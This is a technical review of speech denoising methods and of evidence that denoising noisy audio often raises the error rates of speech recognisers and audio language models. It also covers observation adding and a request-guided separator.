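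The estimate of 6 is an average, and random noise fluctuates around it. About 37% of cells that contain only noise have more than the average power, so some of their noise remains while the cells around them drop to zero. Each isolated cell with leftover noise produces a brief tone. The recording has less noise than before, but these tones have replaced a steady hiss. Boll compared the result to tone generators with random pitches that switch on and off about every 20 milliseconds, and engineers call it "musical noise".

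Berouti and colleagues reduced musical noise by subtracting more than the estimated noise. If the program subtracts three times the average, only about 5% of the noise-only cells survive, but the cell with a power of 10 also disappears, along with any speech in it. A gentler method is to set a floor, which leaves low noise in place of zeros. VOCAL, a vendor of communications software, explains that this noise masks the stray tones. Boll found a similar effect in the pauses between words. Muting them completely made the noise during speech seem louder, so he lowered them by 30 dB instead.

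Even the basic method deletes speech wherever speech and noise together fall below the average noise. Boll recognised this risk but found no loss of intelligibility in a small listening test with one speaker recorded in a helicopter. The program also removes speech when the noise has become quieter since the last pause, because it then subtracts too much.

### The Ephraim–Malah estimator

The SEE paper's Fourier baseline follows Ephraim and Malah (1984), in *Speech Enhancement Using a Minimum Mean-Square Error Short-Time Spectral Amplitude Estimator*. They replaced subtraction with a statistical estimate of the speech amplitude in each cell, chosen to minimise the expected squared error if speech and noise both follow bell curves. The gain depends on two ratios. One, γ, is the cell's noisy power divided by the noise power. The other, ξ, is the speech power that the program expects in the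 cell, again divided by the noise power. With v = γξ/(1+ξ), the gain is

$$G = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\,\frac{\sqrt{v}}{\gamma}\,e^{-v/2}\left[(1+v)\,I_0\!\left(\tfrac{v}{2}\right) + v\,I_1\!\left(\tfrac{v}{2}\right)\right]$$

where I₀ and I₁ are Bessel functions, a standard family of curves. When speech is much stronger than noise, this simplifies to ξ/(1+ξ), the gain of the older Wiener filter.

The improvement over subtraction comes largely from ξ, which lets the program use its result from the previous window. A common rule gives 98% of the weight to the cleaned speech power at the same frequency in that window, and 2% to the current cell's power above the noise estimate. The cell in the earlier example had a noisy power of 10 and a noise estimate of 6. If the previous window had a cleaned speech power of 4, ξ is 0.67 and the gain is 0.57, close to the result of subtraction. If the previous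 window had none, ξ is 0.013 and the gain is 0.08. A continuing vowel therefore passes through, while an isolated burst of noise nearly disappears. This leaves "colorless residual noise", a soft hiss without the tones.

This damages the beginnings of sounds. The first window of a quiet consonant has no speech before it, so it looks like an isolated burst of noise and the program suppresses it.

### Spectral gating

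A spectral gate keeps or deletes whole cells. Sainburg, Thielk and Gentner (2020), in *Finding, visualizing, and quantifying latent structure across diverse animal vocal repertoires*, wrote the gate behind noisereduce to clean recordings of animal calls, drawing on a tool in the audio editor Audacity. RSA-Bench gives its rule as

$$M(t,f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |Y(t,f)| > \mu(f) + \lambda\,\sigma(f) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

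Here |Y(t,f)| is the cell's magnitude, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the noise magnitude at that frequency, and λ sets the strictness. The program multiplies each cell by M.

Random noise with an average power of 6 has a mean magnitude of about 2.17 and a standard deviation of about 1.13. With λ at 1.5, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, at a magnitude of 3.87 or a power of 15. The cell with a power of 10 is therefore removed, while a cell with a power of 16 passes unchanged, including its noise. This typically leaves holes with abrupt edges in the voice. Blurring the mask before applying it softens the edges.

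*High-Fidelity Noise Reduction with Differentiable Signal Processing* (2023) reports that in initial tests with optimal settings, a softer gate, which turns cells down by varying amounts, produced fewer artefacts than subtraction. The best settings vary with the noise. In the main test of *2-Dimensional spectral gating for denoising bioacoustics recordings*, Boussard, Teng and colleagues (2026) chose a separate threshold for each type and level of noise.

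Sainburg and colleagues took the noise statistics from a separate clip of noise, but Boussard and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation from the recording being cleaned, so someone who talks without a break raises the threshold that their own voice must pass. Boussard and colleagues' new method compares the threshold with an average over neighbouring cells, so it tends to keep sounds that extend across several frequencies and drop isolated specks.

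### Wavelet thresholding

The STFT uses windows of one fixed length, while a wavelet transform measures fast changes over short stretches and slow changes over long ones. The simplest version replaces each pair of neighbouring samples with their average and half their difference, so 5 and 3 become 4 and 1. It then repeats the step on the averages. The half-differences, called coefficients, describe slower changes with each round, and every step is exactly reversible.

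Speech concentrates much of its energy in a small number of large coefficients, whereas white noise spreads evenly over all of them. The SEE paper's wavelet baseline follows the statistician David Donoho, whose soft-threshold rule moves every coefficient w toward zero by a fixed amount T:

$$\eta_T(w) = \operatorname{sign}(w)\,\max(|w| - T,\ 0)$$

With T = 3, a coefficient of 7 becomes 4, −5 becomes −2, and 2 becomes 0. A standard choice is T = σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and N is the number of samples. For 30 seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second, T is about 5.1σ, which is high enough to remove practically all white noise, but also removes every speech coefficient below that size. Sounds such as "s" and "f" lose the most because they resemble noise and consist of many small coefficients, so the result sounds muffled. Shouts and barks produce large coefficients,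 so they get through.

It is unclear whether RSA-Bench tested this method. RSA-Bench describes Audio-Denoising as a wavelet approach in its main text but as a U-Net, a neural network that compresses the waveform and expands it again, in its appendix. The results for Audio-Denoising are therefore not evidence about either type of denoiser.

### RNNoise and DeepFilterNet

Developers train a neural denoiser by mixing clean speech with noise, running the mixture through the network and adjusting the weights to bring the output closer to the clean speech. The network can then deal with changing noise, since it doesn't rely on a noise measurement from the last pause in speech.

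RNNoise, made for internet calls, uses a neural network for only part of the denoising. Every 10 milliseconds it measures the energy in 22 frequency bands and some features of the voice's pitch. A small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier moments, predicts a gain between 0 and 1 for each band. The program applies these gains to the spectrum, and a filter tuned to the pitch reduces noise between the voice's harmonics. A band's gain turns down speech and noise together, so it cannot improve the signal-to-noise ratio within the band. The gains help by turning down the bands where noise dominates. This can make the voice sound dull and the remaining noise swell and fade along with the speech.

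DeepFilterNet also starts with gains for bands modelled on human hearing. In a second stage, which covers frequencies up to about 5 kHz, the network predicts a small filter for each cell. The filter combines the cell with those at the same frequency in neighbouring windows:

$$\hat{X}(t,f) = \sum_i C_i(t,f)\,Y(t-i,f)$$

The weights C are complex numbers, so they can correct the phase, which the methods above leave noisy, as well as the magnitude. A steady harmonic of the voice adds up across the windows, while unrelated noise partly cancels. The main risk is over-suppression, which removes quiet speech along with the noise.

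### SEGAN and deep feature losses

Some networks produce a new waveform directly, without using a frequency grid. *SEGAN* (Pascual, Bonafonte and Serrà, 2017) trains one such network, the generator, against a second network, the discriminator. The generator compresses 16,384 samples, about one second of audio, through 11 layers into 8 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. It appends an equal number of random values and expands the result back into a waveform. Shortcuts between matching layers carry fine detail past the compressed stage. The discriminator receives the noisy recording with either the true clean version or the generator's output and learns to tell the two apart, while the generator learns to produce output that the discriminator classifies as the true clean version.

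Several clean signals may fit the same noisy input, and a network that minimises only the average error tends to blur them together. To counter this, the discriminator rewards realistic output. Pascual and colleagues also penalise the difference between the output and the clean waveform, with a weight of 100, to keep the output close to what the speaker said. They name high-frequency artefacts as a possible weakness.

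The SEE paper doesn't expand "DFL" and cites a general survey for the method. The name probably refers to the deep feature loss of Germain, Chen and Koltun (2018), in *Speech Denoising with Deep Feature Losses*. Their 16-layer network also maps one waveform to another, but its training objective uses a separate classifier that recognises scenes and household sounds. They run the clean speech and the denoiser's output through this classifier and penalise differences between its activations in six layers. This comes closer than the other baselines to preserving what an audio model computes from its input, although the classifier was trained to recognise things like beaches and children's voices rather than to transcribe words.

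Both networks were trained on speech at signal-to-noise ratios of 0 to 15 dB. Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested them mostly at -10 dB, and on music and environmental sounds as well as speech. A network that has learned to output only speech will tend to remove a violin as noise, so these tests partly measure how speech denoisers handle sounds they weren't designed for. DFL took 1,156 seconds to process 100 recordings, compared with 4.67 for SEGAN, but DFL ran on a CPU because its code did not support the team's graphics card software. Germain and colleagues report that DFL takes 12 milliseconds per second of audio.

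### Diffusion and SAM-Audio

Developers train a diffusion model by adding more and more random noise to clean speech, and the model learns to undo each step. To clean a recording, the model starts from random noise, or from the recording with extra noise added, and removes the noise step by step. At every step, it uses the noisy recording to steer the result toward speech that fits the recording.

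A diffusion model outputs one plausible version of the clean speech, and a different random start can give another. If noise has covered the first consonant of "pat", the model may produce a clear "bat". Saijo and colleagues call this kind of error a hallucination. A denoiser that only turns cells down would leave a gap or a smear there, which at least shows that something is missing. The diffusion model's guess sounds no different from the words that the microphone picked up.

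Meta's SAM-Audio uses a diffusion model to separate sounds. The user describes the wanted sound, for example with the text "speech", and the model generates a recording of that sound alone. It can also generate several candidates and rank them, which shows that more than one output can fit the same input. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (Islam, Nahar and Hamid, 2026) reports that SAM-Audio brought noisy English speech closer to the clean originals, by an average of 3.7 dB in peak signal-to-noise ratio, but Whisper's error rates rose.

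### How engineers score denoisers

Denoisers aim at three different goals: a small error in the signal, a pleasant sound, and speech that people can understand.

Scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR) measures signal error. It compares the output ŝ with the clean recording s, after scaling s to fit the output as closely as possible:

$$\text{SI-SDR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert \alpha s\rVert^2}{\lVert \hat{s}-\alpha s\rVert^2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\hat{s}\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

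Because of the scaling, volume does not affect the score. An untreated recording has an SI-SDR about equal to its signal-to-noise ratio, so a useful denoiser should raise the score above that. In the birdsong tests by Boussard and colleagues, noisereduce scored 11.65, 8.13, 4.61 and 1.16 dB on recordings with SNRs of 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB. If those SNRs apply to the whole recording, noisereduce improved only the noisiest group, even though the team had tuned it for this score on a sample recording.

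SI-SDR also does not distinguish missing speech from leftover noise. Suppose a denoiser removes all the noise but deletes parts of the speech that hold 10% of its energy. The SI-SDR is 9.5 dB, the same as for complete speech with noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.5 dB. Vowels carry most of the energy in speech, so the missing 10% could include most of the consonants.

Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ), a telecommunications standard, predicts how people would rate the sound. It aligns the clean and processed recordings in time and level, estimates how loud each would sound to a listener, and converts the differences into a score from -0.5 to 4.5. The prediction can be wrong. SEGAN had a slightly lower PESQ score than a Wiener filter, 2.16 against 2.22, but 16 listeners preferred SEGAN in 53% of comparisons and the Wiener filter in 23%.

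Germain and colleagues compared signal error with other predictions of listeners' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| System | Overall quality | Background quality | Speech quality | SNR of output (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 2.63 | 2.44 | 3.34 | 8.45 |
| Wiener filter | 2.67 | 2.68 | 3.23 | 12.28 |
| SEGAN | 2.56 | 2.76 | 3.21 | 14.82 |
| WaveNet-based denoiser | 2.43 | 3.08 | 2.87 | 18.18 |
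| Deep feature loss | 3.22 | 3.33 | 3.86 | 19.00 |

The WaveNet-based system improved the SNR by almost 10 dB, yet its predicted overall quality was lower than that of the untreated recordings. SEGAN's scores are less certain, because Pascual and colleagues report an overall quality of 2.80 for it on the same 824 recordings, which would put it above the untreated audio. The untreated and Wiener scores are almost identical in the two papers, so the difference may come from the version of SEGAN.

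Intelligibility is the share of words that people understand. Boll measured it with the Diagnostic Rhyme Test, in which listeners choose which of two rhyming words they heard. Speech can be pleasant but still hard to understand, for example when a denoiser removes consonants along with the hiss.

None of these goals depends on a language model's answers. If a denoiser removes a detail that people don't miss but an audio encoder uses, PESQ will hardly change.

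Which denoiser counts as the strongest also depends on the goal. In the 2025 URGENT competition, the winning system predicted the clean speech directly, and most of its close rivals combined that approach with a generative model, but listeners preferred some of the generative and combined systems to the winner. RSA-Bench calls DeepFilterNet state of the art only among programs that need little computing power. All eight baselines in the SEE paper and RSA-Bench are based on methods from 2023 or earlier, so poor results for them are weak evidence about the best denoisers of 2026.

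## What happens when denoised audio is given to the model

A denoiser can score well on SI-SDR or PESQ and still make a language model's answers worse. In several recent tests, models usually did better with the noisy recording than with the denoised version.

### RSA-Bench's trial of four denoisers

Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran the denoisers noisereduce, RNNoise, DeepFilterNet and Audio-Denoising on noisy recordings from two RSA-Bench scenes, Classroom and Pasture. They gave the output to three of the benchmark's stronger models: Qwen2-Audio, MERaLiON and Step-Audio-2-mini. The table shows Qwen2-Audio's word error rate (WER) in Classroom as a percentage.

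| Treatment | 1 source | 2 sources | 3 sources | 4 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | 6.47 | 9.95 | 14.63 |
| Audio-Denoising | 5.62 | 10.88 | 18.67 | 30.61 |
| DeepFilterNet | 7.71 | 14.03 | 22.51 | 32.62 |
| RNNoise | 7.73 | 15.08 | 24.62 | 36.48 |
| noisereduce | 12.90 | 24.16 | 38.56 | 55.74 |

Qwen2-Audio had a WER of 3.45% on clean speech, so four noise sources raised its WER by about 11 points. A perfect denoiser could at most remove that increase. Instead, DeepFilterNet raised WER by another 18 points, and noisereduce by another 41. The denoisers did more harm at higher noise levels, where users would most want them.

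The other two models show the same pattern. With four Classroom sources, DeepFilterNet raised MERaLiON's WER from 15.70% to 25.00% and Step-Audio-2-mini's from 11.68% to 28.51%.

The results contain 576 comparisons between a score on denoised audio and the matching score on untreated audio, across all models, scenes, noise levels and tasks. Denoising gave the better score in 56 of them, about one in ten.

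| Task | Denoising better (out of 96) |
|---|---|
| Spoken mathematics | 0 |
| Transcription | 1 |
| Emotion | 10 |
| Gender | 13 |
| Spoken instructions | 13 |
| Spoken questions | 19 |

Denoising improved transcription in only one case, where the WER was 5.66% instead of 5.67%. It never helped with arithmetic. It helped most with spoken questions, where getting every word right matters less, and DeepFilterNet accounted for 10 of the 19 improvements on those questions.

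Some of the exceptions look large. With one Classroom source, DeepFilterNet raised Qwen2-Audio's score on spoken questions from 78.68 to 81.32. It also improved Step-Audio-2-mini's instruction scores in Classroom at all four noise levels, with the largest gain, from 53.4 to 62.6, at one source. But 81.32 and 62.6 are both higher than the same models' scores on clean speech (79.85 and 58.2). A denoiser that only restored the speech should not produce higher scores than the clean recording, so chance variation in the answers or in the judging model probably played a part. The instruction test has only about 100 items.

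Three more exceptions may come from a copying error. Without denoising, MERaLiON scores 81.23 on spoken questions in Pasture with two sources, 73.68 with three and 78.92 with four. The 73.68 is identical to the model's Outdoors score with three sources, and three of the four denoisers give higher scores.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that traditional signal processing does far more damage than modern neural methods. The Classroom results for noisereduce fit this conclusion, but the Pasture results fit it less well. With four sources in Pasture, Qwen2-Audio had a higher WER after RNNoise (81.43%) than after noisereduce (73.63%).

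The choice of scenes also put noisereduce at a disadvantage. It is meant for steady noise, but Classroom and Pasture consist largely of coughs, keystrokes and animal calls. The trial left out Extreme Weather, which has continuous rain and wind. It also did not run the denoisers on clean speech, so it does not show how much they reduce performance on clean audio.

### Medical speech and voice commands

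In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) measured the harm done by denoising. Staff at EkaCare, an Indian health technology company, recorded 500 mock consultations in English. The team added hospital background noise or short sounds, such as beeps and slamming doors, at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 30 and 50 dB, and white noise at three fixed amplitudes. They cleaned every recording with MetricGAN+, a neural network trained to maximise listening-quality scores such as PESQ.

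Four systems transcribed the audio: Whisper large-v3, NVIDIA's Parakeet, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and EkaCare's own Parrotlet-a. Parrotlet-a is an audio language model of the usual design, with Whisper's encoder, an adapter and a medical language model. Before computing the WER, the team removed differences in how the systems write numbers, units and contractions.

Denoising raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of system and condition. The increase ranged from 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points, with a mean of 7.8 and a median of 3.3. The table gives the WER, in per cent, before and after denoising for two of the harder conditions.

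| System | Hospital noise at 10 dB | Loudest white noise |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 8.82 → 25.83 | 16.19 → 51.11 |
| Parakeet | 10.86 → 16.79 | 15.58 → 27.48 |
| Gemini | 7.34 → 12.32 | 11.20 → 57.77 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.22 → 9.24 | 7.69 → 22.46 |

The score of 40 out of 40 is less broad than it sounds because half of the combinations had little or no added noise. Four had none, and another 16 had an SNR of 30 or 50 dB. At 50 dB, the noise has a hundred-thousandth of the power of the speech. Hospital noise at that level raised Whisper's error rate by less than 0.1 points, so a perfect denoiser could have lowered it by only that much, while MetricGAN+ raised it by 3.3 points. At 10 dB, a perfect denoiser could have lowered the error rate by about 2.3 points, but MetricGAN+ raised it by 17.

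These results are strong evidence against using this denoiser when the recogniser is already robust to the noise. They are weaker evidence about severe noise, since none of the stated SNRs is below 10 dB, and Chondhekar and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold below 0 dB.

A language model can often work out what a garbled sentence meant, so a higher WER does not always matter. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, Fela and Mowlaee (2026) therefore tested whether denoising changes how a language model interprets the transcript. They transcribed 2,974 recorded voice commands with Whisper and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite assign each transcript to one of 77 intents, such as booking a train ticket. Compared with clean speech, noise at 10 dB changed the chosen intent for 13.5% of the commands. Denoising the noisy commands with MetricGAN+ raised this to 31.8%.

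Most of these changes did harm. For 18.9% of the commands, the language model chose the right intent on clean speech and a wrong one after denoising with MetricGAN+. Noise alone caused the same error for 6.0%. A wrong transcript can be fluent and contain no sign of the error. In one example, Whisper transcribed "Recommend a movie for me" as "Thank you" after denoising, and the language model classified it as a greeting.

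### SAM-Audio and Whisper

MetricGAN+ dates from 2021, so a newer and larger model might do better. Islam and colleagues tested SAM-Audio, Meta's diffusion-based separator, with five sizes of Whisper. Their Bengali test set had 929 clips from YouTube, mostly travel videos with traffic, music and overlapping speech. Their English set had 824 clips with noise added by computer. They prompted SAM-Audio with "speech", then used Whisper to transcribe both the original clips and SAM-Audio's output.

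Denoising raised the WER in all ten combinations of Whisper model and language, but only four are informative. On Bengali, the four smaller Whisper models already had WERs above 110% on the untreated audio, so their transcripts could hardly get worse. On English, Whisper small and large-v3 had untreated WERs of 110% and 119%, although the much smaller base model had a WER of only 10.5%. Something other than noise, perhaps a decoding setting, must have gone wrong in those two runs.

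| Language | Whisper model | Untreated WER (%) | After SAM-Audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | large-v3 | 65.83 | 77.35 |
| English | tiny | 16.12 | 26.63 |
| English | base | 10.53 | 21.66 |
| English | medium | 18.65 | 27.43 |

The four usable results agree well, with increases of about 9 to 12 points. SAM-Audio did bring 72% of the English clips closer to the clean originals, as measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio. When Islam and colleagues sorted the clips by difficulty and plotted the running average of the errors, the average was higher with SAM-Audio than with untreated audio over most of the range, so a few very bad clips do not explain the result. They used only the smallest version of SAM-Audio and had it generate one candidate per clip. A larger version that ranks several candidates might do less harm.

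### Denoised audio inside the model

Zhang, Tian and colleagues looked at a stage before the transcript by comparing the model's embedding of a clean recording with its embedding of the noisy version, before and after denoising. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If denoising worked as intended, it would raise the similarity to the clean embedding.

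The table gives the results for MiniCPM-o 2.6 on speech.

| Treatment | -5 dB | 0 dB | 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Fourier method | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Wavelet method | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| SEGAN | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| DFL | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

In this case, every denoiser moved the embedding further away. Across the whole experiment, which covered three models, three kinds of audio (speech, music and everyday sounds) and seven noise levels, denoising lowered the similarity in 251 of 252 comparisons. In the remaining one, the similarity rose from 0.6523 to 0.6525.

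The results at 30 dB show most clearly how denoising itself affects the embedding, because there is hardly any noise to remove. DFL lowered this model's embedding similarity to 0.87, about the same as for untreated speech with clearly audible noise at 10 dB (0.86).

However, cosine similarity gives every direction equal weight, and some shifts may be harmless. For example, a change in tone of voice can move an embedding without changing the words. Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether a shift comes from what the denoiser added or what it removed.

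### Why denoising can do harm

A denoiser cannot restore what the noise has destroyed, so it helps only if it makes the remaining speech easier for the model to use, and if this gain outweighs any new damage. Researchers have suggested three reasons why denoising so often makes the model's performance worse overall.

One explanation is that the models have already learned to handle noise. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied recordings from the internet, many of them noisy, and many audio language models start from Whisper's encoder. Such a model loses little accuracy in moderate noise, so a denoiser can't improve it much. The small possible gains in the medical study fit this explanation.

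Results on dysarthric speech, which is slurred or weak because of a neurological condition, also fit the explanation that the model is already familiar with noise. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that denoising could help an unmodified Whisper recognize dysarthric speech, but generally brought no additional benefit once the researchers had trained Whisper further on dysarthric recordings. Familiarity with noise can explain why denoising brings only a small gain, but not why it raises the error rate.

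The second suggestion is that denoisers leave artefacts unlike anything in the model's training data. If the only problem is that these artefacts are unfamiliar, training the model on denoised recordings should solve it. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, ran a test of this kind with classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease from a person's description of a picture. They trained the classifiers on one collection of recordings and tested them on another, using five denoisers.

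For every denoiser, a classifier trained on denoised speech did better when the test speech had gone through the same denoiser. But the best result, an F1 score of 0.745, still came from training and testing on the original recordings. This suggests that unfamiliar audio was not the only problem and that the denoisers also removed something useful. The test set has only 56 recordings, so a score near 0.745 has a margin of error of roughly ±11 points. The consistency across denoisers is therefore more convincing than any single difference.

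Sun and colleagues also gave the original and denoised versions of 552 recordings to Kimi-Audio, an audio language model, without training it to detect Alzheimer's. Denoising raised its F1 score for recognising patients from 0.67 to 0.73 but lowered its score for recognising healthy speakers from 0.66 to 0.45, as the model labelled speakers as having Alzheimer's more often. Denoising had the same effect when the prompt included a transcript, lowering the score for healthy speakers from 0.67 to 0.23.

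The third suggested explanation for the harm is that denoising removes useful cues, such as faint consonants. MetricGAN+ is a good test case because it only scales the magnitude of each time-frequency cell and keeps the noisy phase. The damage it does must therefore come from cells it turned down too far, or from the uneven pattern this leaves. Lost cues would also explain why the harm in RSA-Bench grew with the noise, because the more noise a cell contains, the harder it is to remove without also removing speech.

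The types of error suggest the same thing. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) analysed several recognisers' transcripts of denoised speech. Most errors were substitutions, probably because the recognisers confused similar sounds. Whisper left out the fewest words, but at low SNRs it inserted the most, sometimes repeating a phrase over and over. A recogniser that tends to output text even when the audio contains little information will fill a gap in the speech with invented words, as with the "Thank you" above.

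None of these experiments fully separates the effects of artefacts from those of lost cues, since a denoiser produces both. Islam and colleagues say their results do not establish the mechanism.

### Turning the denoiser down

Huo, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition*, found a way to take the effect apart. Many denoisers multiply each time-frequency cell by a complex number, M = Ae^{jφ}, where A changes the magnitude of the cell and φ its phase. Huo and colleagues replaced this number with

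$$M_{\alpha,\gamma} = A^{\alpha} e^{j\gamma\phi}$$

and varied α and γ separately between 0 and 1. With both at 0 the recording stays as it was, and with both at 1 the denoiser works at full strength. Suppose the denoiser wants to multiply a cell's magnitude by 0.1, a cut of 20 dB. At α = 0.25 the factor is 0.1^0.25 ≈ 0.56, a cut of only 5 dB. Noise and faint speech both stay largely in place.

The test used 1,648 noisy English recordings with SNRs from -7.5 to 17.5 dB. The recognisers were Whisper large-v3 and a version of wav2vec 2.0 that its developers had fine-tuned on 960 hours of read audiobooks. The table gives the WER in per cent, with the phase left unchanged.

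| Denoiser | Recogniser | No correction | Best setting | Full magnitude correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRCRN | wav2vec 2.0 | 17.13 | 10.20 (α = 0.85) | 10.42 |
| FRCRN | Whisper | 6.44 | 5.57 (α = 0.25) | 6.46 |
| MossFormerGAN | wav2vec 2.0 | 17.15 | 9.43 (α = 0.60) | 9.56 |
| MossFormerGAN | Whisper | 6.50 | 5.27 (α = 0.30) | 5.69 |

Denoising cut wav2vec 2.0's errors by about 40%, and it worked fine at nearly full strength. Whisper did best with light denoising. At full strength, the denoiser FRCRN eliminated Whisper's gain, while another denoiser, MossFormerGAN, preserved part of it.

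Both recognisers received the same waveforms, with the same artefacts and missing cues, so whether denoised audio is harmful depends on the recogniser. For wav2vec 2.0, which made almost three times as many errors as the other recogniser on the untreated recordings, the benefit of less noise easily outweighed the damage. This supports the view that a model's own tolerance of noise is a major factor in whether denoising harms its performance, although the two recognisers also differ in design and in the form of their input.

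Huo and colleagues also tested a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained for robustness. Its WER on the untreated recordings was 17.20%, no better than the ordinary version's, and FRCRN helped it almost as much as it helped the ordinary version. Because the model was not more robust in this test, the comparison can't show whether noisy training alone removes the benefit of denoising.

Correcting the phase did not consistently reduce errors. At each recogniser's best magnitude setting, adding FRCRN's full phase correction increased them. Phase can still matter to human listeners, but developers who want better transcripts have more to gain from adjusting the magnitude.

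Huo and colleagues chose the best settings using the same recordings they tested on, so the figures are slightly optimistic. The ideal strength, α, also varied between recordings. Choosing the best α for each one would lower Whisper's WER with FRCRN from 5.57% to 3.74%, but this requires knowing the correct transcript in advance, so 3.74% is a limit on what tuning α could achieve. On a second set of recordings, with simulated echo and background noise, the best setting lowered Whisper's WER only from 24.02% to 23.97%, and full correction raised it to 25.80%.

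### When denoising first is likely to help

The case against denoising rests on a small and rather weak selection of denoisers. All the results in the medical study, and the main one in the study of voice commands, come from MetricGAN+. Zhang, Tian and colleagues ran their four baselines at the settings recommended in the original papers, without adjusting them for audio language models or for noise at -10 dB. A different denoiser can reverse the result. Huo and colleagues compared six denoisers at full strength on the recordings in their main test, where Whisper had a WER of 6.54% without denoising. MetricGAN+ raised it to 10.59%, but MossFormerGAN lowered it to 6.05%. All six improved SI-SDR and PESQ, so a better score on these measures does not guarantee a better transcript. MossFormerGAN did score highest on both, but MetricGAN+ had the second-highest PESQ and the second-highest WER of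 the six.

Most of the evidence concerns speech recognisers and transcription. There is less direct evidence on audio language models, and some of it is positive. Yin and colleagues report gains across noise levels from a separator that takes the user's request into account.

Denoising is most likely to help when the noise does serious harm and the denoiser has good information about what to remove. Echo cancellation is the clearest example. In a video call, the microphone picks up the other person's voice from the loudspeaker. Fela and Mowlaee simulated this with an echo at least as loud as the user, and Whisper often transcribed the wrong person. The language model's choice of intent changed for 83.6% of the commands. An echo canceller reduced this to 40.4%. Unlike an ordinary denoiser, it receives a copy of the loudspeaker signal, which helps it estimate the echo to subtract.

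The same study tested a program that removes room echo and found that intents changed for only 10.8% of the commands. The study did not test the untreated echoing speech, so the program may have helped, made no difference or done harm.

Denoising also looks promising for unusual noise. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) tested denoisers on speech recorded in MRI scanners, which are loud. On one set of raw recordings, Whisper had a WER of 11.35%, with a large uncertainty of ±6.78 points, and three denoisers lowered it to between 6.05% and 9.62%. When conventional signal processing had already cleaned the same set, Whisper's WER was 6.09% before denoising, and the denoisers made almost no difference. Across five collections of processed recordings and three recognisers, the denoiser RE-USE lowered the WER in 11 of 15 comparisons, but the median improvement was only 0.23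 points.

Denoising is also worth trying with a recogniser trained on little noisy audio, such as the audiobook version of wav2vec 2.0. For a model built on a Whisper encoder and used in moderate noise, the untreated recording is the safer default. A developer who still wants to denoise can limit the damage by starting with a weak setting rather than full strength, or by mixing some of the original recording back into the output.

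A small trial can show how much denoising, if any, suits a particular product. Huo and colleagues suggest testing several denoising strengths, including zero, on a small set of recordings with known transcripts, and repeating the trial whenever the denoiser, the recogniser or the type of recording changes. For an audio language model, the trial should use questions that users ask, since a denoiser that doesn't reduce accuracy on spoken questions can still severely reduce it on arithmetic.

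## Choosing which sounds to keep from the user's question

The denoisers in the last section mostly kept speech and removed everything else, whatever the user had asked. Focus-Then-Listen, a system by Yin and colleagues, uses the request to decide whether to keep the speech or the other sounds.

### How Focus-Then-Listen works

A separator first splits the recording into a speech track and a non-speech track. A language model called the router then receives the user's request, but not the recording, and outputs "speech", "non-speech" or "mixture". The system blends the chosen track with the original recording and passes the result to the audio language model.

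The default separator is SNSep, which the team trained on 50 hours of speech mixed with 50 hours of other sounds. It masks cells of a time-frequency grid and has a separate output branch for each track.

The router's prompt allows "speech" only if the speech is clearly sufficient and the other sounds add nothing useful, and "non-speech" only if the other sounds are clearly sufficient and the speech adds nothing useful. In all other cases, including doubtful ones, the router must choose "mixture", which passes the original recording through unchanged. The prompt assigns emotion to speech, and laughter and coughing to non-speech.

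If r is the original recording and t the chosen track, the blended output is

$$z = \alpha t + (1-\alpha)\,r$$

The weight α is 0.5 for speech and 0.9 for non-speech. Suppose a recording contains speech s and noise n at an SNR of -10 dB, and the separator works perfectly, so t = s. The output is then 0.5s + 0.5(s + n) = s + 0.5n. Halving the noise's amplitude cuts its power to a quarter, which raises the SNR by about 6 dB, to about -4 dB.

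Blending reduces the effect of the separator's mistakes. With a weight of 0.5, if the separator adds an artefact e to the speech track, only 0.5e reaches the model. If it deletes a faint consonant, the blend restores the consonant at half its amplitude, along with half of the noise around it. But this weight also limits the SNR improvement to 6 dB, even with a perfect separator. A weight of 0.9 allows up to 20 dB but lets through 90% of the artefact.

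### Observation adding

Speech recognition engineers call this blending observation adding, because it adds the observed recording back to the denoised one. Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022) explained why it helps in *How Bad Are Artifacts?*. They split a denoiser's errors into leftover noise, which a fixed mix of the original speech and noise could produce, and artefacts, which are the remaining errors. When they scaled each part separately, shrinking the artefacts lowered the WER greatly, while changing the leftover noise had much less effect. Adding back the original recording introduces no new artefacts, so the existing ones make up a smaller share of the sound. A follow-up, *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024), again found artefacts more harmful than leftover noise.

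This doesn't show whether denoisers do harm mainly by adding sounds or by removing useful cues. A deleted consonant also counts as an artefact here, because mixing the full speech and noise signals at any fixed levels would not leave that gap.

The best weight depends on the recording and the recogniser. In *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) run the recogniser on the original and the denoised version, then weight each in proportion to the recogniser's confidence in its transcript. If the confidence is 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the denoised version, the original gets a weight of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. The recogniser then transcribes the blend, so the method takes three passes instead of one.

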